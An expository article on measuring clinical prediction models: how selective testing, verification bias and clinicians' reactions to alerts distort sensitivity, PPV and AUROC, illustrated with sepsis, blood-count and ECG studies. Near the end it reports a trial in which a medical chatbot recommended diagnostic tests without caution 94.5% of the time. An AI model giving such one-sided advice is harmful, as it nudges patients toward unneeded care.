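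Using each patient's highest score creates another problem, which comparing the two models only partly removes. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours, when the Epic model had scored them about 15 times. The typical patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours, long enough for about 258 scores. The highest of 258 scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 15, even if the patients are equally ill. Counting only the scores before an order leaves septic patients with even fewer, while patients who never got one of the four orders keep the scores from their whole stay. A score unrelated to sepsis would therefore produce a result below 0.5, which may explain the 0.47.

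A hospital that wants to know whether alerts help before doctors act should count false alarms over the whole stay, because they occur throughout it. The Michigan result is strong evidence that the alerts do not help in this way, but much weaker evidence about why the score failed. To isolate how much the score relied on clinicians' existing suspicion, evaluators could compare each septic patient just before the first order with patients who had been in hospital equally long and had no such order yet.

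Even that would depend on how well the four orders mark the moment of recognition. Lactate was the first of them in 47% of the septic stays, and some of those tests may have been routine, so the recorded time of recognition would be earlier than any actual suspicion. A doctor might also worry for hours and order only a blood count, in which case the recorded time would be too late.

### Has the newer version passed the same test?

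Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital system can train it on its own patients. Its inputs still include medications and procedures. Two groups have since evaluated the predictions it made before clinicians' orders and found much better results, although neither repeated the Michigan analysis exactly.

Wong and colleagues evaluated a sepsis model at four health systems, using the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the sign that clinicians had recognized sepsis. Across the sites, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria and from 0.80 to 0.90 before clinicians recognized sepsis. At Michigan, it fell from 0.82 to 0.80. The first version of the model, running silently on the same patients, performed worse at every site.

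The Oregon result is perhaps the most persuasive. The stricter cut-off there shortened the typical warning for correctly flagged patients from 10.3 hours to 3.4, so it must have removed many late predictions, yet the AUROC fell only from 0.85 to 0.82. But the evaluation excluded septic patients who met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the new version is unreliable for them. Such patients made up 30% of all septic patients at Michigan. For the septic patients who remained, either sepsis had developed later or a clinician had already ordered a blood test.

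Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) followed Kamran's method more closely in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, which covered 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. Clinicians there could not see the scores, so the scores could not have influenced their orders. Counting only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC under two of the study's three definitions of sepsis, and lowered it slightly under the third.

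One of the two unaffected definitions is Sepsis-3, the standard one in research, but its result is less reassuring than it seems because the study dated Sepsis-3 onset from the culture or the antibiotics. The evaluation therefore already stopped at about the time of the order, and the stricter rule could remove little more. The definition that showed a fall is the best test of the three because it dates sepsis from abnormal vital signs and failing organs.

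The result for lactate orders was different. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average PPV over all possible cut-offs) rose from 0.24 to 0.38. Both would normally have fallen if the model had only become worse at ranking the same patients. The average PPV depends heavily on how common sepsis is, so its rise suggests that the restriction left a different group of patients, in which sepsis was more common.

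In the same study, the AUROC was also 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, with no restriction on orders. This group had a sepsis rate of 10% instead of 3%, and it excluded the two thirds of visits that ended with the patient going home. Patients who go home are easy to rank below those with sepsis. The fall in AUROC before lactate orders could therefore come entirely from which patients remained in the analysis, or partly from the model relying on those orders. These two AUROCs are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

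The second version could also pick up clinicians' suspicion through its training. Hospitals train it to predict Sepsis-3, a label that depends on clinicians ordering cultures and antibiotics. The model therefore learns partly to predict what doctors will do, and orders placed before the culture, such as an early blood count, may help it. An evaluation that uses only predictions made before the culture cannot detect this.

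In August 2025 Epic reported that 95 health care organisations were using the second version. More than 100 were still using the first.

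## How can measured performance change when the model does not?

Sensitivity, PPV and the AUROC depend on both the model and the cases used to evaluate it. When clinicians change which patients they test or run the model on, they change those cases, so these measures can change even if the model does not. The direction of the change is not always obvious, but simple arithmetic explains most of it.

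### Which cases end up in the evaluation

Suppose that in one month a ward has 5,000 occasions when doctors could run a model that predicts whether a blood result will be abnormal. The result would be abnormal on 500 of them (10%). Doctors run the model only when they suspect a problem, which happens 1,000 times. They test the blood each time and find 300 abnormal results (30%).

Let x stand for a case's features, meaning the inputs the model receives, and y for its outcome, which is 1 if the result is abnormal and 0 if it is normal. Then p(x,y) is the share of all 5,000 occasions with features x and outcome y, and q(x,y) is the chance that the hospital both queries and labels such a case. E[q] is the average of q over all the occasions, which is simply the share of them that end up in the evaluation. The evaluated cases follow the distribution

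p(x,y) q(x,y) / E[q]

Dividing by E[q] only makes the shares add up to one. On this ward, doctors queried 300 of the 500 abnormal cases, so q averages 0.6 among them, and E[q] is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. The formula gives 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.3, which matches the 30% the doctors found. If q were the same for every case, it would cancel out, and the evaluated cases would have the same case mix as the whole ward.

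The probability q is the chance that someone queries the model about a case multiplied by the chance that a queried case gets a label. If the chance of a query changes, the model may serve different patients. The evaluation is still correct for those patients, but it measures performance in a different group from last year's. If some queried cases get no label, the evaluation leaves out patients the model served, so it can be wrong even for the group the model serves. When the model runs at a test order, nearly every queried case gets a label, and most of the selection happens at the query. When it runs on a schedule, nearly every case is queried, and most of the selection happens at labelling.

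### Adding routine queries to queries made on suspicion

Now the hospital starts running the model on the other 4,000 occasions. To keep label selection out of the example, suppose the hospital tests the blood every time. Among the 1,000 queries made on suspicion, the model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. The table shows two possibilities for the routine queries.

| Cases | Abnormal, flagged | Abnormal, missed | Normal, flagged | Normal, not flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
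|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 on suspicion | 210 | 90 | 140 | 560 | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| 4,000 routine, same specificity | 140 | 60 | 760 | 3,040 | 70% | 80% | 15.6% |
| All 5,000 | 350 | 150 | 900 | 3,600 | 70% | 80% | 28% |
| 4,000 routine, specificity 95% | 140 | 60 | 190 | 3,610 | 70% | 95% | 42.4% |
| All 5,000 | 350 | 150 | 330 | 4,170 | 70% | 92.7% | 51.5% |

If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the pooled PPV falls from 60% to 28%. The model still flags the same fraction of abnormal cases and the same fraction of normal ones, but there are now nine normal cases for every abnormal one, up from just over two, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags.

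The second possibility is more realistic. Patients whom nobody was worried about are often plainly well, so the model should be less likely to flag them wrongly. If specificity is 95% among the routine cases, pooled specificity rises from 80% to 92.7% while PPV falls from 60% to 51.5%. A manager would conclude that the model had improved if they tracked specificity, but that it had got worse if they tracked PPV. Nothing has changed for a patient queried on suspicion, since the first row of the table still applies.

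Epidemiologists call this kind of variation the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood glucose for diabetes. Every test makes some errors, most often on people near the cut-off, so its sensitivity and specificity depend on how many people in the group are close to it. When a test moves from patients with suspected disease to a general population, its specificity typically rises and its sensitivity falls, because the disease that remains to be found is milder.

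The ward example optimistically assumed that sensitivity stayed fixed. If the model detected only half of the 200 abnormal cases among the routine queries, pooled sensitivity would drop to 62% and PPV to 48.4%, while specificity would remain 92.7%.

A hospital cannot work out its new positive predictive value (PPV) just by combining the new prevalence with the old sensitivity and specificity, which may also have changed. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a test for bacterial infection that had a sensitivity and specificity of 97% in a study comparing patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients. In a general practice where 10% of patients have such an infection, those figures would give a PPV of 78%. A study of the same test in the general population found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, which would give a PPV of only 50%.

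Prevalence and PPV can even move in opposite directions. In the study of the 15-minute sepsis score by Tuttle and colleagues, clinicians could not see the score, and the researchers applied one alert threshold to patients of all ages. These are the results when each hospital stay counted once:

| Age | Stays with sepsis | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
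| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% |

Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, but an alert was less likely to be correct in the oldest group. The model flagged about a third of the older patients without sepsis, probably because many of them were ill in other ways, and these false alarms lowered PPV more than the higher prevalence raised it. Sensitivity and PPV are imprecise for the youngest group because only 54 of those patients had sepsis, but the fall in specificity is estimated from thousands of patients. If a hospital began using the model mostly for older patients, sensitivity would rise and specificity and PPV would fall, even with the same model and threshold.

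### When only some of the predictions get a label

So far the hospital has tested every patient for whom it queried the model. Suppose instead that doctors test routine patients only if the model flags them. With 95% specificity in this group, the model flags 330 of the 4,000 routine patients. The other 3,670 get no label, so the evaluation excludes them, including 60 abnormal cases that the model missed. Among the 1,330 labeled patients, sensitivity appears to be 80% (350 of 440) and specificity 63% (560 of 890). Among all queried patients, the true figures are 70% and 92.7%. PPV is still 51.5%, because every flagged patient was tested.

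Medical statisticians have long called this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with an imagined cancer-screening programme. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan, and 75 of these have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Counting only the biopsied people gives a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%.

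Because some people with normal scans did have a biopsy, an evaluator can correct for the selection. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) shows that weighting each selected case by E[q]/q(x,y) restores the original distribution exactly, provided every kind of case had some chance of selection. In the screening programme, each biopsied person with an abnormal scan represents 1.33 people, and each with a normal scan represents ten. If the decision to have a biopsy depended only on the scan, the corrected sensitivity is 57% and the corrected specificity is 91%, almost the reverse of the naive figures.

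The correction depends on very few patients, though. The five missed cancers now count as 50, so finding one more or one fewer would change the sensitivity by about five percentage points. If nobody with a normal scan had a biopsy, as on the ward where doctors tested only flagged patients, there would be no results from that group to weight.

PPV is unaffected in these two examples because the label depended only on the model's output, but labels often depend on other factors too. Pathologists can usually confirm whether a thyroid nodule is cancerous only after a surgeon has removed it, and surgeons remove the nodules they are worried about. According to *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis*, this selection was the most frequent source of bias in the studies it reviewed. Cancer is more common among operated nodules than among all the nodules that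 doctors assess, which tends to raise PPV and lower the share of negative results that are correct.

A model that moves to a new hospital can be affected by both kinds of selection at once. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate how large a model's errors would be at the new hospital before anyone has collected outcomes there. They give each labeled case from the old hospital two weights, one for how much more common such patients are in the new hospital and one for how unlikely they were to get a label in the old one. They also add a correction for errors in the weights. They tested the method on intensive-care records from several American hospitals, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the model's true errors. Their method had the least bias in the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original hospital's, and estimates from methods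 that corrected for only one kind of selection could be far from the true values.

Ulichney and Coston also applied the method to real laboratory outcomes, such as a raised troponin (a sign of heart damage), which exist only for patients whose clinicians ordered the test. For some outcomes and hospitals, the model's uncorrected error was well below their corrected estimate. Nobody can say which figure was closer to the truth, because the untested patients have no result. The method assumes that the recorded features account for who got a test. In a simulation where an unrecorded factor affected both the testing and the outcome, every method they compared became biased.

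### Five ways of choosing the labeled cases

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated selection in a setting where the true performance was known. Each dataset had 10,000 cases with two features and a yes-or-no outcome. The model was the very formula that generated the outcomes, so its probabilities were exactly right. It could still not rank the cases perfectly, because the outcomes were partly random. The researchers then hid some of the labels in five different ways:

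1. They kept half of the labels at random.
2. They kept mostly hard cases. The chance of a label was highest where the predicted probability was 50% and fell as it moved towards 0% or 100%.
3. They kept mostly easy cases, with predictions far from 50%.
4. They kept every negative case but only half of the positive ones.
5. They kept every positive case but only half of the negative ones.

The table gives the results on the labeled cases, with a flag for any predicted probability above 50%.

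| Labeled cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | AUROC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (the truth) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| 1. Random half | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| 2. Mostly hard | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.68 | Correct |
| 3. Mostly easy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.91 | Correct |
| 4. Mostly negative | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.84 | Risks look too high |
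| 5. Mostly positive | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.84 | Risks look too low |

The same model has AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.91 in the same population, a gap that would normally suggest two very different models. A hospital may create the hard-case scenario itself, as Corbin and colleagues show with a simulated deployment in which alerts lead doctors to skip the most predictable tests.

Weighting each labeled case by the inverse of its probability of being labeled recovered the true figures in all five scenarios. But the researchers had set those probabilities themselves, and a hospital would have to estimate them.

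### Why discrimination and calibration respond to different things

The AUROC, sensitivity and specificity measure discrimination, which is how well a model separates cases with the outcome from cases without it. In the simulation, either discrimination or calibration changes while the other stays the same, because they depend on different distributions. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) explains that discrimination depends on the distribution of the features among cases with a given outcome, while calibration depends on the distribution of the outcome among cases with given features.

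In the hard-case scenario, q depends only on the features, x. Among patients with the same features, those with and without the outcome are equally likely to get a label. If 20% of such patients have the outcome, 20% of the labeled ones do too, so calibration does not change. The AUROC falls, however, because most patients with a predicted risk of 5% or 95% are no longer in the labeled group. Most of the remaining pairs have similar predicted risks, such as 45% and 55%, and the model often ranks them wrongly because the patient with the lower risk often has the outcome.

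In the last two scenarios, q depends only on y. If half of the positive cases are hidden at random, the scores of the rest have the same distribution as before. A random positive case is therefore just as likely to outrank a random negative one, and sensitivity and specificity also stay the same, but calibration changes. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 20%, and 20 of them have the outcome. Hiding half of the 20 lowers the observed frequency to 10 in 90, or 11%, so the model appears to overestimate risk. Hiding half of the other 80 instead raises it to 20 in 60, or 33%, so the model appears to underestimate risk. In both cases, its probabilities were exactly right. PPV changes for the same reason.

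Bayes' rule covers all of this in one line. For patients with features x,

odds among evaluated cases = true odds × q(x,1)/q(x,0)

where the odds are the number of cases with the outcome for each case without it. If selection depends only on features, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay as they were. If it depends only on the outcome, the ratio is the same for every patient, so all the odds shift by one factor and their order is unchanged. When Corbin's team hid half of the negative cases, the ratio was 2. The odds behind the PPV went from 3 to 1 up to 6 to 1, which is the 0.86 in the table.

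The first version of the ward example also fits this rule. Sensitivity and specificity were the same for queries made on suspicion and routine queries, so among cases with the same outcome, the original selection did not depend on whether the model would flag them. The second version does not fit the rule, because normal cases that the model would have flagged were more likely to arouse suspicion than other normal cases.

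The rule for selection on features holds less exactly for real models than for the simulated one, because real models' probabilities are not exactly right for every kind of patient. Suppose a model gives a 20% risk both to a group whose true risk is 10% and to an equally large group whose true risk is 30%. The model looks well calibrated across the two groups combined. If doctors start to query the model more often for patients in the second group, the observed frequency rises above 20%, even though the doctors selected only on features. Van Amsterdam proves that calibration is stable for a model that is right at every value of x, and notes that otherwise the average calibration will generally change.

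He also links the two kinds of selection to two kinds of prediction. Prognosis usually runs from causes to effects, as when age and cholesterol predict a heart attack. Settings then differ mainly in their patients' features, so calibration should carry over and discrimination should vary. Diagnosis usually runs from effects back to causes, as when a doctor infers pneumonia from a fever. Settings then differ mainly in how common the disease is, so discrimination should carry over and calibration should vary. He checked this against 1,170 later evaluations of 342 heart-disease models. The relative change in AUROC from the original study had about eight times the variance among prognostic models as among diagnostic ones. That agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the evaluations concerned diagnostic models, and he had no data to test the predictions about calibration.

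### Why clinical suspicion can disturb both

Clinicians do not choose patients by either rule. A doctor deciding whether to order a test knows much of what is in the record and also notices unrecorded signs, such as grey skin. These signs are more common in patients who have the condition, so q depends on the outcome as well as on the features. The ratio q(x,1)/q(x,0) also varies between patients. If a patient's record is alarming, the doctor orders the test however the patient looks, and the ratio is close to 1. If the record is reassuring, the doctor orders the test only when the patient looks ill, and the ratio can be large.

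Suppose a perfectly calibrated model predicts a 10% risk for 1,000 patients and a 40% risk for another 1,000. Doctors test everyone in the higher-risk group. In the lower-risk group, they test 80% of the patients who have the condition, because those patients look ill, and 10% of those who don't.

| Predicted risk | With condition | Without | Tested, with condition | Tested, without | Observed among tested |
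|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 900 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 40% | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 | 40% |

Among tested patients, those with the low score have the condition more often than those with the high score, and the model appears to underestimate risk in the low-score group almost fivefold. The AUROC, counting ties as half, falls from 0.70 among all 2,000 patients to 0.48 among the tested ones, which is worse than chance. The results from tested patients therefore misrepresent both the calibration and the discrimination of a good model. The numbers are extreme, but the doctors' behaviour is sensible.

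This effect is hard to measure in real patients because those who were not tested usually have no recorded outcome. In *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, Delord (2026) avoided this problem by predicting death in hospital, which is recorded for every patient. He split 11,362 intensive-care stays by whether staff had measured lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, on the first day. He then built a model from routine data, such as age, heart rate and kidney function, using only the patients with a lactate result, 18.4% of whom died.

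For the patients without a lactate test, the model predicted an average risk of 12.3%, and 10.3% died. The routine data therefore explained about six of the eight percentage points separating the death rates of the tested and untested groups. The remaining two points (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 3.17) are what one would expect if clinicians ordered lactate partly because of signs the model lacked. Part of that gap could have another cause, since the tested patients were much less conscious on average and a simple model may misrepresent how risk varies with its inputs in the untested patients. But Delord also found that ventilated patients and those with an arterial blood sample were more likely to have a lactate test, even after allowing for the model's inputs. Ventilation and arterial sampling were recorded but not included in the model, so selection on recorded data leaves calibration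 unchanged only if the model uses those data.

When Delord estimated the missing lactate values from the tested patients and added lactate to the model, the predictions for untested patients were still two points too high. Such estimates assume that untested patients have the same expected lactate as tested patients with the same routine data, but the clinicians had probably left those patients untested partly because they looked better.

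The effect on discrimination may be much larger. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, studied models that use an ECG (a heart tracing) to predict whether a patient needs a blocked artery opened or bypassed. Doctors learn this from catheterisation, an invasive test they reserve for patients they are worried about. Some heart attacks show clearly on the ECG, but unstable angina, a dangerous shortage of blood to the heart, can leave it normal, and doctors then rely on symptoms and other findings. Among catheterised patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign that the doctor had another strong reason to worry.

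The researchers trained three models on catheterised emergency patients, and the models reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 on patients of the same kind. Among patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the same models had AUROCs of 0.38 to 0.48 for predicting a major heart event or death within 30 days. An AUROC below 0.5 means that patients with higher model scores tended to have fewer events.

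The two sets of figures concern different outcomes, so the drop is not due to selection alone. Some untested patients were probably too frail for the procedure, and frail people have more events for many reasons. But the outcome was predictable from the ECG. A model trained on catheterised patients in Chongqing to recognise completely blocked arteries, which usually leave a mark on the ECG, scored 0.71 in the same untested patients. Another model, trained on the same Chongqing patients to predict heart attacks and unstable angina together, scored 0.52. For this second model, the number of events was high among patients with the highest scores and among those with the lowest.

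Schubert and colleagues reproduced the reversal in a simulation where they controlled how doctors chose whom to test. It appeared only when the model could not detect some of the disease and doctors ordered tests based on signs of that disease. The researchers then tried to correct the reversal with weights. This worked when the weights were based on patients' true chance of being tested, which accounted for the sign that only the doctors could see, but not when they were based on the model's inputs alone.

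## Do clinicians change their testing and querying once a model is in use?

Randomised trials show that clinicians often order tests differently when they can see a model's predictions, although the effect ranges from large to none. Hardly any studies have examined whether clinicians also change how often, or for whom, they query a model, so this is much less clear.

### An alert against repeat blood counts

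Many hospital patients have a complete blood count (red cells, white cells and platelets) every morning, whether or not anyone expects a change. Xu and colleagues found 792,397 cases over three years in which clinicians at Stanford repeated one of the 20 most common tests within 24 hours. The chance that a patient's next result would be normal rose with the number of normal results in the past week. Xu's team suggested showing clinicians the predicted result when they order a test.

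Stanford's SmartAlert runs its model on a schedule, and a clinician's order only determines whether the clinician sees the prediction. Every six hours, the software sends each patient's data to the model, which estimates the probability that the next blood count will stay within a range that clinicians have agreed to call stable. The software stores this prediction. If a clinician then orders blood counts to be repeated daily or more often, and the stored prediction is "stable", an alert interrupts the order.

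Liang and colleagues tested the alert in a randomised pilot of 9,270 admissions to eight acute care units in two hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. Patients whose clinicians saw the alert had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the next 52 hours, compared with 1.82 in the control group, a reduction of 15%. The researchers found no harm in the safety outcomes they tracked, though a pilot of this size could miss a rare harm.

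An earlier conference report on SmartAlert, covering July to November 2024, found a larger effect. The software randomly assigned patients to have the alert either displayed or logged silently. Within 28 hours, 47% of patients whose alert was displayed had another blood count, compared with 66% of those whose alert was logged silently, a relative reduction of 29%. But the alert was displayed for only 146 patients and logged silently for 489. Such an uneven split would almost never occur by chance if patients were equally likely to be assigned to either group, and the report doesn't explain it.

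The two results also use different measures. If a doctor puts off Tuesday's blood count until Wednesday, the patient counts as having avoided a test under the 28-hour measure but perhaps not under the 52-hour one. Some of the larger effect may therefore reflect tests that were postponed rather than avoided. The two study periods also overlap, so the earlier result does not independently confirm the later one.

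### What happens to the model's labels

Fewer blood counts also mean fewer labels, and the missing tests were ones the model had predicted would be uninformative, as in the deployment Corbin and colleagues simulated. In the earlier report, clinicians who dismissed the alert most often said the test was medically necessary. Others cited an upcoming or recent procedure, a drug that affects blood counts, a need for monitoring, or a belief that the patient was not stable. Such patients' blood counts are more likely to change. An evaluation based on the remaining tests could therefore make the model look worse even if its predictions were as good as before.

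The model's predictions may not have been very accurate to begin with. When it predicted a stable result and a blood count followed within 28 hours, the count was stable 87% of the time. But the published sensitivity of 77% and specificity of 44% imply that about 83% of all counts in that window were stable, whatever the model predicted. A prediction of "stable" was only slightly more reliable than assuming that every patient would stay stable. So clinicians may have responded mainly to the interruption, in which case a plain reminder might have worked nearly as well.

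### A prompt that needed no model

A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) shows how much a prompt can do without any prediction. It concerned HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months and so rarely needs repeating within 30 days. In Xu's Stanford data, however, 6.7% of inpatient HbA1c tests came within 24 hours of the previous one.

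*Point of care randomization (POCR) engine* (Sarkisian, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that assigns a patient to a trial group when a clinician starts an order. Over three months in 2025, it enrolled 333 adult inpatients whose clinicians had started to order a repeat HbA1c test within 30 days of the last one. For 172 patients, the clinician saw an alert that gave the date and result of the last test and advised against another. For the other 161, no alert appeared.

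Clinicians signed 18 orders in the alert group (10%) and 104 in the control group (65%). The alert removed the order by default, so a clinician who still wanted the test had to ask for it. Clinicians clicked "lab still needed" in 34 cases but never signed the order in 16 of them. The researchers randomised patients rather than clinicians, and 25 clinicians treated patients in both groups. If the alert made those clinicians more careful with control patients too, the true effect was larger than the measured one.

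The alert followed a fixed rule rather than a model's prediction, so the trial is evidence only that prompts change orders. The rule was easy to accept, the alert showed the earlier result, and the test did not go ahead unless the clinician acted. Any of these could explain why the effect was so much larger than SmartAlert's. To measure how much the prediction contributes, a hospital would have to randomise clinicians' orders to either a model-based alert or a reminder that looks the same but doesn't use the model.

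Clinicians in the control group saw no alert but still abandoned 35% of the HbA1c orders they had started, which shows why studies of such alerts need a control group. *A Campus-Wide Best Practice Advisory to Reduce Potentially Unnecessary CBCS*, by Saxena, Yang and colleagues, evaluated a rule-based blood-count alert at four New York hospitals without one. The alert fired 193,000 times in two and a half years, and in nearly 37,000 cases (19%) the clinician did not order the test, which the paper reports as a 20% reduction in orders. Some of those clinicians would probably have dropped the order without the alert, although the proportion may be quite different from the 35% for HbA1c. When clinicians overrode the alert, their most common typed reasons included "trend" and "monitor", so many of them wanted the repeat result to check that nothing had changed.

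### Alerts that suggest a test

Other models screen for undiagnosed disease, so their alerts should lead to more tests. The best-studied example analyzes electrocardiograms (ECGs) for signs of a low ejection fraction, meaning the heart's main chamber pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. An echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, can confirm it.

*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports the EAGLE trial, which randomised 120 American primary care teams. The trial included 22,641 adults who had no history of heart failure and had an ECG as part of their ordinary care. Half the teams could see the model's result. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a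 similar trial of a different model in 13,631 inpatients at a Taiwanese hospital who were not under a cardiologist's care. This trial randomised patients rather than doctors.

Because both trials identified flagged patients in the control group too, they can show what doctors would have done for the same kind of patient without the alert:

| | EAGLE, result shown | EAGLE, result hidden | Taiwan, result shown | Taiwan, result hidden |
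|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% | 17.1% | 17.3% |
| Echocardiogram, flagged patients | 49.6% | 38.1% | 36.7% | 42.5% |
| New diagnosis, flagged patients | 19.5% | 14.5% | 13.0% | 8.9% |
| Diagnoses per echocardiogram, flagged patients | 39% | 38% | 34% | 20% |

The EAGLE figures in the last row assume that every diagnosis came from an echocardiogram.

In EAGLE, the alert led to more scans of flagged patients, but flagged patients were only 6% of the total, so the overall scan rate hardly changed. In both groups, about 17% of unflagged patients had a scan. The extra scans found disease about as often as the ones doctors would have ordered anyway.

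According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians received an email that suggested an echocardiogram, and further emails if they neither ordered one nor explained why not. The increase of 11.5 percentage points is therefore the combined effect of the prediction and the reminders.

In the Taiwanese study, doctors who saw the alert ordered no more scans for flagged patients, and perhaps slightly fewer, yet they found more disease. They probably chose differently which flagged patients to scan, perhaps because they asked a cardiologist more often (for 29% of flagged patients, compared with 24% in the control group), though Tsai and colleagues only looked at consultations after seeing the data. Doctors reading the scans may instead have known about the warning and been quicker to call a borderline result low. That seems less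 likely, because the clearest increase was in moderately low ejection fractions, between 31% and 40%, rather than in those just below the cut-off of 50%.

The same algorithm ran at the same hospital over the same months on two randomly divided groups of patients. Among flagged patients who had a scan, its PPV was 20% in one group and 34% in the other. A hospital that compared PPV before and after launch might conclude that the model had improved, when doctors had only changed which flagged patients they sent for a scan.

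### Why an unchanged total can mislead

Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined the two trials and found that the overall rate of echocardiograms was 1.02 times as high with access to the model (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09). They updated their search in September 2026 and found two more trials under way but no more completed ones. A third finished trial, in pregnant and recently pregnant women in Nigeria, required a scan for everyone in the intervention group, so it can't be used to measure what doctors choose to order.

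The ratio of 1.02 is useful for a hospital budgeting for scans. It is less useful for checking a model because it hides changes among flagged patients. It averages a rise among these patients in one trial with a possible fall in the other, and more than nine in ten patients in both trials had no flag.

Ahmed and colleagues also give the model's PPV among scanned patients in EAGLE as about 19.5%. But that figure is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, and half of the flagged patients had no scan. Calculating it this way treats missing labels as negative. If every diagnosis came from a scan, the PPV among scanned patients was about twice as high.

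Predictions do not always change what clinicians do. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a randomised trial of a model that used health records to flag patients who might have undiagnosed dementia. Of the patients whose clinics used the model, 27.8% had a diagnostic assessment, compared with 29% under usual care. But combining the model with a patient questionnaire raised the share of patients with a new diagnosis from 12.4% to 15.4%. Clinicians may have taken a flag more seriously when the patient's answers supported it, or the questionnaire may have found patients whom the model missed.

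### Tests can change because patients have used a model

Hospitals can see their own alerts in their records, but patients also consult chatbots before appointments. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised access to a medical chatbot before more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital. Access raised the share of visits with diagnostic tests by 2.7 percentage points, from 23%, and lowered the share with a prescription by 4.6 points, from 87%. When the chatbot mentioned tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, whereas it attached warnings to most of the drugs it discussed.

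Only 17% of patients with access used the chatbot, and they were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital. If access affected only those who used it, testing rose by about 16 points among them. The extra tests therefore did not come evenly from all patients, and the mix of reasons for testing would have changed during the experiment for a model that learned from this hospital's orders.

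Chen and colleagues also tested whether doctors changed their habits. They randomly assigned some doctors to have no patients with access to the chatbot, and compared them with doctors who had patients both with and without access. Patients without access received similar care from both groups of doctors, and the difference between the groups disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. Only about one in twelve of the exposed doctors' patients used the chatbot, so the trial does not rule out an effect on habits if most patients used one.

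### Do clinicians query a model more as they get used to it?

None of these trials measured a change in queries, such as doctors starting to order ECGs for more patients because they wanted the model's prediction. SmartAlert's model runs every six hours regardless of what clinicians order, and the ECG trials compared patients who already had an ECG.

Testing Sherman and colleagues' conjecture about more frequent use would require tracking queries to an on-demand risk model for months, and no published study seems to have done this. The closest evidence comes from language-model assistants, which clinicians consult by typing a question or an instruction. Software can log every use of these assistants, but most of that use is unrelated to predicting a patient's risk.

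The largest set of hospital logs comes from Duke University's Scout, an assistant that searches one patient's record at a time and cites it in its answers. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users between September 2025 and August 2026. The study was observational and had no control group.

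Monthly use of Scout rose about tenfold between February and July 2026. New users explain much of this, especially after 9 July, when Duke opened Scout to 8,306 clinicians' accounts. But clinicians who already had it could also change their habits quickly. In one week in June, before the wider launch, tasks rose by 55% but active users by only 9%, so the average active user ran about 42% more tasks than the week before.

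At the same time, many people stopped using Scout. Among users followed for long enough, 60% used it in the month after their first, 48% in the third month and 46% in the sixth. The group was different and smaller at each point, and most of the people included had joined before the general launch, many as volunteers. Clinicians who joined in July had started too recently to show whether they would keep using it.

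Use was also uneven, with the 20% of users who ran the most tasks per active day accounting for 59% of all tasks. If an on-demand risk model were used in a similar way, its cases would come mostly from the patients of a few clinicians who used it often, and the mix of patients could change when one of them moved to another ward.

Some use seems to be driven more by routine than by curiosity. In 45% of tasks, the clinician used a saved instruction or one already used for another patient. A doctor who runs the same instruction on every new admission has effectively turned on-demand use into scheduled use. Yeh and colleagues don't show whether that percentage rose over time.

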